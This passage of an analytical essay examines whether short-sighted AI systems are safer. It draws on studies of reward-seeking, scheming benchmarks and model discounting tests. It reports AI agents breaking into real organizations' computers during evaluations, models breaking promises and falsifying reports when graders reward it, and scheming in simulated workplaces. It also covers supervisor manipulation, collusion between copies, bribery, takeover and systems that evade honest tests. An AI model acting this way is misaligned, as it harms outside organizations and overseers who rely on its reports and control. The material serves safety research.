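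Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9. An engineer gives 9 points for surveying a crack and 10 for the repair that can follow, which ends the task. A myopic agent maximizes only the score for its current step. To give an ordinary agent, which also counts future rewards, the same incentives, we would reward the survey with 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 and the repair with 10. The ordinary agent then values the survey at 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, the same as the engineer's score. An ideal agent would make the same choices under either kind of training. Planning ahead would help it equally in both, so we have no general reason to expect myopic training to produce an agent that doesn't plan.

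The equivalence no longer holds if the agent can tamper with its own training. An agent trained on future rewards then has a reason to seek situations where it can raise them, while a myopic agent has much less reason to. MONA removes this kind of incentive. Ngo accepts the difference but doesn't think it matters much in practice. He expects that a system able to tamper with its training would already have wanted to before training rewarded it for doing so.

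Ngo also thinks that myopic agents could manipulate their supervisors. Suppose an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and a supervisor scores each paragraph by how much it will help the finished book. The AI plans to include a lot of pro-AI propaganda. To score the opening, the supervisor has to predict the later chapters, and if the prediction is detailed enough, the propaganda may persuade the supervisor before the AI has written it. A vaguer prediction would be safer but make the supervisor worse at judging openings. Ngo thinks that a supervisor who can't foresee the propaganda in any detail probably also can't predict details such as which bolts a rocket will need in six months.

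Shah agrees that myopic training is unlikely by itself to produce myopic cognition. He supports myopic training because mistakes in approval seem less dangerous than mistakes in reward. A small error in a reward function can make a catastrophe the best way to score well, but a small error in approval rarely does, because an overseer who sees an agent trying to take over will disapprove. Ngo replies that an overseer who approves of actions for their consequences will also approve of useful means, such as gathering resources.

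Their disagreement is partly about how capable the overseer will be. Shah hopes that overseers with AI assistance will remain more capable than the agents they train, so they could judge an action by more than its predicted results. If he is right, myopic training is worth using, but its safety depends on a good overseer rather than on the agent being short-sighted.

### Systems that want to score well

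A system successfully trained to care about nothing after its current episode may still care about its score. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, calls systems "fitness-seekers" if they want to do well in training or to be the ones that developers select. Its *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that such motives are plausible because they are simple and work on almost any task. A schemer must also reason that doing well now will serve some later aim. That reasoning never changes what the schemer does in training, so it might fade and leave only the wish to do well.

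Fitness-seekers can have quite different horizons. The table's last column describes what each would do if developers honestly offered it immediate reward for revealing its motives.

| What the system wants | How far its concern extends | Would it reveal itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for its current action | Whatever affects that action's credit | Probably |
| Reward in its current episode | To the end of the episode | Probably |
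| To be the system that its developers deploy | Usually through the deployment | Probably not |
| A long-run aim, with good scores as a means (a schemer) | Possibly decades | Probably not |

Developers might be able to use MONA, which scores each action separately, to produce systems motivated only by credit for their current action. When they deploy such a system, they could set the approval part of the score to zero and credit each action, like the whole episode, according to the final result. The system would then be just as useful as one motivated by reward for the whole episode.

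Taking over the world with a single action would be almost impossible. A short-sighted AI would have to cooperate with itself across many actions, but once it controlled the rewards, it would have no selfish reason to share them with its earlier actions. Redwood Research doesn't find this very reassuring, because the AI would give up almost nothing by sharing, and even a slight inclination to repay the earlier actions would be enough to make the cooperation work.

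### Measuring the pull of the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research tested how strongly a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks will earn reward. In their motivating example, they asked a model still in training for a random odd number. Stray text in the prompt implied that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

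A model may distrust claims in its prompt, so the researchers changed its beliefs through training. They made two copies of the same model and trained them on invented articles, papers and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders reward a certain style of programming, while OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure is

grader gap = how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy does

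If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that sided with OpenAI's leadership would have a negative gap. Comparing two copies is necessary because a single copy might adopt the style for other reasons. For example, it might infer that users want the style, or be primed to use it by reading about it so often.

The researchers applied this to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training. When the documents instead set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed fairly close to zero. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not to authority in general.

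The same was true of honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then couldn't finish its task without it. The model's beliefs about what graders rewarded affected whether it kept its promise much more late in training than early on. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

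To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues also tried it on a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. On one coding style, the trained model's grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

These are good reasons to think that reinforcement learning can make a model care about its grader, but they are little evidence about the model's horizon. The researchers count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or wants it in order to avoid modification and gain influence later. A short-sighted reward-seeker and a patient schemer could therefore have the same grader gap.

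### Why a short-sighted reward-seeker might be safer

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) argues that most fitness-seekers are easier to manage than schemers. They often want things that take few resources to provide, so people could satisfy them in the way Mallen proposes. A system that cares only about this episode's reward also has little reason to sabotage the training of a model that will replace it next year.

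Copies of a short-sighted AI don't share a goal. If developers use one copy to monitor another, the monitor gets its reward for reporting misbehaviour and gains nothing from the other copy's success. Two copies of a schemer would want the same future and might cover for each other.

A reward-seeker should also be easier to notice. It can't wait years for a better opportunity, so it may make a clumsy attempt to raise its score now. Developers could run what Redwood Research calls an honest test, in which they truthfully offer the system control of its own training in a sealed environment and see whether it gives itself the maximum reward. A reward-seeker should accept even if it knows the developers will then refuse to deploy it. The main problem is that the system may not believe the offer.

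### What a small long-run motive can do

Real systems are unlikely to have only one motive. Suppose the dam delegate cares almost entirely about today's score, but also gives the long run a weight of 0.001. Its daily report earns 10 points whether or not it recommends that the council extend the delegate's mandate. The extension would be worth 500 to the delegate in the long run, which counts for 0.5 today. Since the immediate rewards are equal, even this small preference is enough to make the delegate include the recommendation.

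Now suppose the council gives the delegate an honest test. The delegate can take 10 points and face retirement, or decline and keep a future worth 5,000 points, which counts for only 5 in its decision, so it takes the 10. The council learns that the delegate seeks reward but sees no sign of its long-run motive. Redwood Research similarly expects small long-run motives to have little effect on honest tests but to make long-term sabotage and collusion between copies considerably more likely.

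Many harmful actions barely reduce a system's immediate reward, particularly when nobody is likely to notice them. For those actions, a system that gives the future almost no weight can be much more dangerous than one that gives it none, because even a small weight on later gains may be enough to motivate them. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on a short horizon.

A small long-term motive may also grow. A system that cares only about current reward has no reason to pass on its goals, but one with a long-run aim has a reason to recruit other copies through shared notes or memory. Only one copy would have to develop such an aim for it to start spreading. A system that wants to be deployed could also change once it is deployed, because it may then have little left to gain in the near future, and its slight concern for later years would start to decide what it does.

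Developers could make matters worse by training away the signs of dangerous motives that they notice. If they penalize a system for accepting a genuine offer of reward in a test, they may get one that doesn't care about reward, but they may also get one that no longer believes such offers or has learned to wait. Repeatedly selecting against visible misbehaviour therefore favours the patient systems that developers were trying to avoid.

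### Why very capable systems remain dangerous

Redwood Research expects the earliest harm from fitness-seekers to come from poor work. These AIs try to do well only where someone might check, and safety research is hard to check. Developers could end up with a lot of impressive-looking research that doesn't make their next system safe. This requires no long-term plan, so a shorter horizon would not prevent it.

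A system whose wants are easy to satisfy can also be easy to bribe. Another AI, or a person trying to gain power, could promise it a high reward for helping to carry out their long-term plan. The short-sighted system might help even if it expected the reward only after they had won.

A capable enough system might also take control for itself. Its modest goals protect people only while it considers cooperation more reliable than force, which is also true of Forethought's risk-averse systems.

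The system would also need enough time to take over. If it gets its reward after a single small task, it probably can't take over before then. If it regards an entire deployment as one episode, it might have time, and a fast system can do a great deal even in a short episode. Developers can reduce the risk by giving systems smaller jobs, although the systems will then cooperate less well on large projects. Redwood Research isn't sure that systems powerful enough to take over would still be fitness-seekers, because longer-term aims might have replaced their original ones by then.

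### Break-ins for the sake of a test

Two sets of incidents in 2026 showed that AI agents will break into other organizations' computers while pursuing a near-term task. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the break-in for METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another were in contact, and about 700 took part in the attack. The investigators judged that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation was scored.

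Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had also gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during tests, and the company later reported a fourth case. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error made this untrue. In a September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

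An agent can have a motive for seizing access without planning for the next decade. Wanting to do well on the current test may be enough if something outside the test would help. Such motives don't depend on later payoffs, so the case for myopia never covered them.

The incidents are much weaker evidence of how far ahead the agents cared. An agent might have wanted to learn how an evaluation is scored to raise its current score, to do better on later evaluations, or to gain long-term influence. The OpenAI agents worked together over several days, but they may have done so either because they cared about something beyond their own tasks or only because each expected to benefit from what the others found. A mistaken belief that nothing was real could explain much of Claude's recklessness without any long-term aim.

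The cooperation at Hugging Face also weakens the hope that selfish copies will be bad at working together, but doesn't refute it, because shared information about the scoring could help every agent. A harder test would be whether one agent would report another for a reward, which these events don't settle.

### Agents with and without a long-term goal

In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested five language models in 400 simulated workplaces. Each agent had an ordinary short-term task that it was meant to be able to finish honestly. The researchers varied whether the agent also had a long-term goal and whether it faced pressure, such as a threat of replacement. They counted an agent as scheming if it covertly pursued a misaligned aim.

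Without a long-term goal or pressure, the models schemed in 22% to 32% of cases. Pressure alone added 2 to 8 percentage points, while a long-term goal alone had a far larger effect.

| Model | Scheming rate with a long-term goal |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% |
| o1 | 74% |

The long-term goals were also goals of gaining power, including self-preservation, self-improvement and influence over others. One goal was to make the agent's organization depend on the agent so that it would stay in use. An agent that followed its instructions by pursuing such a goal at the expense of its task already met half of the definition of scheming. We can't tell how much of the increase came from the length of the goal and how much from its content, so the result is weaker support for keeping AI systems short-sighted than it looks.

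The scenarios were also unusually likely to produce scheming. Ruan and colleagues kept only those in which at least one model had schemed when given a long-term goal and a hint about how to pursue it. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often agents scheme in ordinary work.

The language model that judged the agents may have been too ready to label them as scheming. In a comparison with human labels, it flagged every agent that people had labelled as scheming, but about one in six of its flags was wrong. Its overall accuracy was 83%, the same as the share of its flags that were correct. Because it missed no scheming agents, the two figures can match only if it flagged every agent in the sample. The comparison therefore didn't show whether it could recognize an agent that wasn't scheming. This makes the scheming rates for agents without a long-term goal especially uncertain, because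 most of those agents were supposedly not scheming.

To isolate the effect of the horizon, researchers would have to give agents the same goal with different deadlines. One agent might have to keep its access to a computer system until the end of the session, and another for five years. If both schemed equally often, the danger would come mainly from wanting access at all. If the second schemed much more often, that would be the first direct evidence that a short horizon makes AI safer.

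## How patient current models are, and whether their patience can be set

Both sides of the argument assume that someone can choose how much weight an AI system gives the future, and then check that the choice worked. A developer who wanted a myopic maintenance agent would need to confirm that it was myopic, and a council that asked for a delegate with a discount factor of 0.95 would want to know that the factor wasn't actually 0.99 or 0.5. Researchers have begun to measure the patience of language models, mostly by asking them the questions that psychologists ask people.

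### A smaller sum now or a larger one later

The standard test offers a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later, such as $50 today or $80 in 100 days. Psychologists usually fit people's answers with a hyperbolic curve, which values a sum A that arrives after t days at

A/(1+kt)

A higher k means less patience. At k = 0.013, a typical figure for people, the $80 is worth about $35 today (80/2.3), so a person would take the $50. At k = 0.005, the $80 is worth about $53 today (80/1.5), so a model with that rate would wait.

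The break-even point for this choice is k = 0.006, so a single answer shows only whether someone's k is above or below that. The usual questionnaire therefore has 27 choices with different break-even points. Researchers pick the k that fits the most answers, and the share of answers it fits indicates how consistent they are.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave this questionnaire to four models. The fitted k was 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and 0.0016 for the larger Qwen3-8B, a Gemini model and a Claude model. The paper puts the models' rates at three to eight times lower than the human rate, but the low end comes from asking Qwen3-4B to answer as a heroin user. Without such a persona, the range is about five to eight. At k = 0.0016, a sum loses half its value after 625 days, compared with 77 days at the human rate.

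A k of 0.0016 is patient only by the standards of the questionnaire. At that rate, the payoff of 30 from the council's 20-year project would be worth about 2.4 today, less than the 7.0 at which the impatient council valued it. A delegate would need a k below about 0.0003 to approve the project.

The questionnaire's delays run to about six months, so extending the curve to 20 years is risky, and the models don't seem to follow it that far. With a k of 0.0025, Qwen3-4B should prefer $20,000 in six months, worth about $13,700 today, to $100,000 in ten years, worth about $9,900. In another of the paper's tests, it chose the $100,000 about 97% of the time. People also discount large sums less steeply than small ones. A k fitted to questions about $50 is therefore a poor guide to how a delegate would decide about a large, long-term project such as a dam.

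### Patience that depends on the question

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also adjusted the later sum in each question, up to 20 times the sooner sum, to find where the model's choice switched. Qwen3-4B's switching points implied a median k of 0.018, higher than the human figure. For Qwen3-8B the median was 0.057, although the search found a switching point for only 8 of the 27 questions. The human figure comes from the ordinary questionnaire, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Still, the apparent patience of both models largely disappeared when the researchers changed the sums.

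Reasoning aloud before answering made Qwen3-4B less patient. In one case the model turned down $620 in a week for $31 today, giving immediate access to the money as its reason. When the later sum was $85, its reasons had also included inflation. Qwen3-8B weighed the options more carefully when it reasoned aloud, and became very patient when it did so as a heroin user. It chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions, on the grounds that this might help its recovery, and in one case it chose $54 in 117 days over $54 immediately. Its answers resembled advice about recovery more than the choices of real heroin users, who discounted about twice as steeply as other people in the study that introduced the questionnaire.

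The reasoning didn't always match the answer, either. Qwen3-4B, also playing a heroin user, took $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but chose to wait when the later sum rose to $925, even though it gave almost the same argument for taking the money today both times.

Some of these answers may not reflect a discount rate at all. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) separately varied the delay and the extra payment for waiting, with choices such as $11 today or $25 in seven days. Anyone who discounts should require a larger premium for a longer wait. Most of the open models they tested showed no such regular pattern, and Qwen3-4B accepted smaller premiums for longer waits. Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception, but switching its thinking mode on or off changed the premiums it required. A k can be calculated for any set of answers, so although 89% of Qwen3-4B's questionnaire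 answers agreed with its k, this doesn't show that k is a stable property of the model.

### Choosing for a deadline

If a council could tell a delegate what time horizon to use, it might not care about the delegate's default patience. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested whether models follow such instructions, using 30 models and 960 prompts for each. The model had to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. Most prompts told it to pick the option with the greatest benefit within a stated time. If that time was one, two or five years, only the $20,000 would arrive in time, so the researchers counted it as the coherent choice.

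Only the frontier models (the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini) made the coherent choice 95 to 100% of the time. Qwen3-4B usually chose money that would arrive too late. A later version, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, scored 50% because it nearly always picked whichever option came first.

Without a deadline, there is no correct answer, so the choice should reflect the model's default. In those cases, the order of the options affected some of the frontier models much more than the small ones.

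| Model | Coherent choices, deadlines of 1 to 5 years | Chose the later sum with no deadline, when it came first | Chose the later sum with no deadline, when it came second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24% | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 50% | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | About 99% | 83% | 92% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly picked the second option, so averaging its two figures would wrongly suggest that it is moderately patient. A model can therefore follow a stated horizon perfectly and have no stable patience of its own. This may be good enough for a delegate that always receives explicit instructions, but the lack of stable patience would matter more for one that has to decide for itself how far ahead to look.

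According to the paper, the Claude models passed by using a rule of thumb, taking the sooner sum whenever the deadline was under ten years. But a model that reasoned correctly about when the money would arrive would also switch at ten years, when the larger sum becomes available. Better evidence for a rule of thumb is that the smaller Claude models' answers began to depend on the order of the options at deadlines of 20 and 50 years. Moving the larger payment to year seven would distinguish the two explanations, since a model that reasoned about delivery would then switch at seven years.

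### Changing patience with a prompt

The deadline test gives a model a date. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) instead told models only to be more or less future-oriented, which had little effect on most of them. Each model saw a list of choices between sooner and later payments and gave the number of the first question on which it would wait. The researchers converted that number into a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95, so the largest possible gap between a future-oriented and a present-oriented prompt was 0.33.

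Of 12 models, only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini came close to that gap. GPT-4o became less patient when told to be future-oriented. Some models gave the same answer whatever the prompt, and answers from others varied almost at random. The two that responded well were the ones designed to reason before answering. Most leading models now do this, so the result probably understates how much a prompt can change current models' patience.

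The same two models chose later payments when told to act as a finance minister or as an AI, and sooner ones when told to imagine living through a disaster. If a sentence can set a model's patience, a present-biased council could undo its own choice at any time by changing the sentence.

A principal can set the patience of a decision more reliably by applying the discount factor to the model's scores, as Fulay and colleagues did in some of their trustee votes. The principal could then check the arithmetic, but the model would still produce the scores and could skew them if it had a preference about the result.

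### Changing patience from the inside

Developers can also try to change a model's patience directly. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Rios-Sialer and colleagues recorded the activations of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 as it read 300 pairs of choices, each with one immediate and one long-term option, and averaged the difference between the two options' activations. They then shifted the model's activations as it ran by adding or subtracting a multiple of this average difference.

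This shifted the model in both directions. At the most effective setting tested, the odds of a long-term completion relative to a short-term one rose by a factor of about 3.4. The model's advice on what a team with a major problem should focus on also changed. It was normally to communicate clearly, but it turned to resilience and shared purpose when the model was shifted towards the long term, and to immediate communication and deadlines when it was shifted towards the short term. At a strength of 60, slightly above the highest setting in the main test, the output became incoherent.

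Another language model scored the advice under instructions to look for words about time, among other things. The scores may therefore partly reflect a change in vocabulary. A delegate that used words like "future-ready" more often wouldn't necessarily make more patient decisions, such as repairing the dam.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier on activations from one layer, and it identified whether a choice was immediate or long-term with 99.2% accuracy. They suggest that developers might monitor such activations during high-stakes work and intervene if they drift. This would be useful, but the classifier detects what the text is about. Hubinger's myopic imitator would need to represent the long term just as clearly to write a fifty-year plan, even though it wouldn't care whether anyone carried the plan out.

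A single place to intervene may also be harder to find in larger models. In nine Qwen3 models, the researchers replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output from a run in which the model had made the other choice. Attention layers move information between words. The best layer restored about 90% of the difference between the two runs in the smallest models, but only about 20 to 30% in models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The figures for the smallest models are less reliable because some of those models barely distinguished the prompts even before the replacement.

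### Waiting for a marshmallow

All these tests end once the model has chosen. An agent that really has to wait must make the same choice again and again, and may give in. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapts the marshmallow test to measure this. At each of about 20 steps, an agent read in its prompt how many minutes had passed, then either waited or ate the marshmallow for 1 point and left. Agents that waited to the end got 2 points.

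In 19,200 runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, 76% of agents waited to the end. About half of the rest gave in at the very start. The result depended heavily on the character each agent was assigned. An agent playing a child had about 66 times the odds of eating in any minute as one playing an adult. Nearly every agent waited when the researchers removed both the characters' ages and the descriptions of how much they liked sweets. Agents gave in more often when they could see what others were doing or had to question themselves before each decision.

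The persona results look like imitation of stories in which children offered a marshmallow tend to eat it. Waiting was also no burden to the agents, because a minute was only a line of text, and the marshmallow and the points existed only in the simulation. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses delayed gratification only to stress-test whether an agent stays consistent over many turns. Researchers do not appear to have published a test of patience in which an agent bears real consequences over weeks or months.

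### What a test of concern would need

When a model chooses between $50 and $80, it is writing about money it will never receive. Its answer may repeat what people in its training text would say, or what a sensible adviser would recommend. A model that cares about its grader, as the reward-seeking tests suggest some do, may choose to wait because it expects the grader to approve of patience, even if it cares about nothing after today. These choices don't show what an agent would do to secure a later outcome, such as whether it would hide a mistake or resist replacement.

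To measure a concern horizon, researchers would have to offer an agent a choice between something it demonstrably wants now and a benefit that arrives later, and vary only the delay. Suppose they train an agent to maintain dams in a long-running simulation. It can do repairs worth 10 points today, or build a tool that will allow an extra 30 points' worth of repairs on a later date. If it builds the tool only when that date is at most 20 days away, it might have a discount factor of about 0.947 a day or a hard cut-off at 20 days. Researchers could distinguish the two by raising the later benefit to 300 points. An agent that discounts would then build the tool for dates up to about 62 days away, while one with a cut-off would still stop at 20.

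The researchers would also need to ask the agent what it expects the tool to achieve, because an agent that can't foresee the benefit will look as though it doesn't care about it. They would have to make sure the agent didn't expect today's grader to reward it for building the tool. In some runs, another agent should take over before the tool is useful. An agent that stops building in those runs probably cares about its own future score, while one that continues may care about the dam.

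Some of the choices should let the agent favor the long run without giving up anything today, because an agent that gives the long run a weight of only 0.001 would look perfectly myopic in the main test.

Even then, a patient choice would be easier to interpret than an impatient one. If an agent gives up reward today for a result 20 days away, with no other reason to do so, its horizon is at least 20 days. An agent that declines may be short-sighted, but it may also have recognized the test and stand to gain from looking short-sighted.
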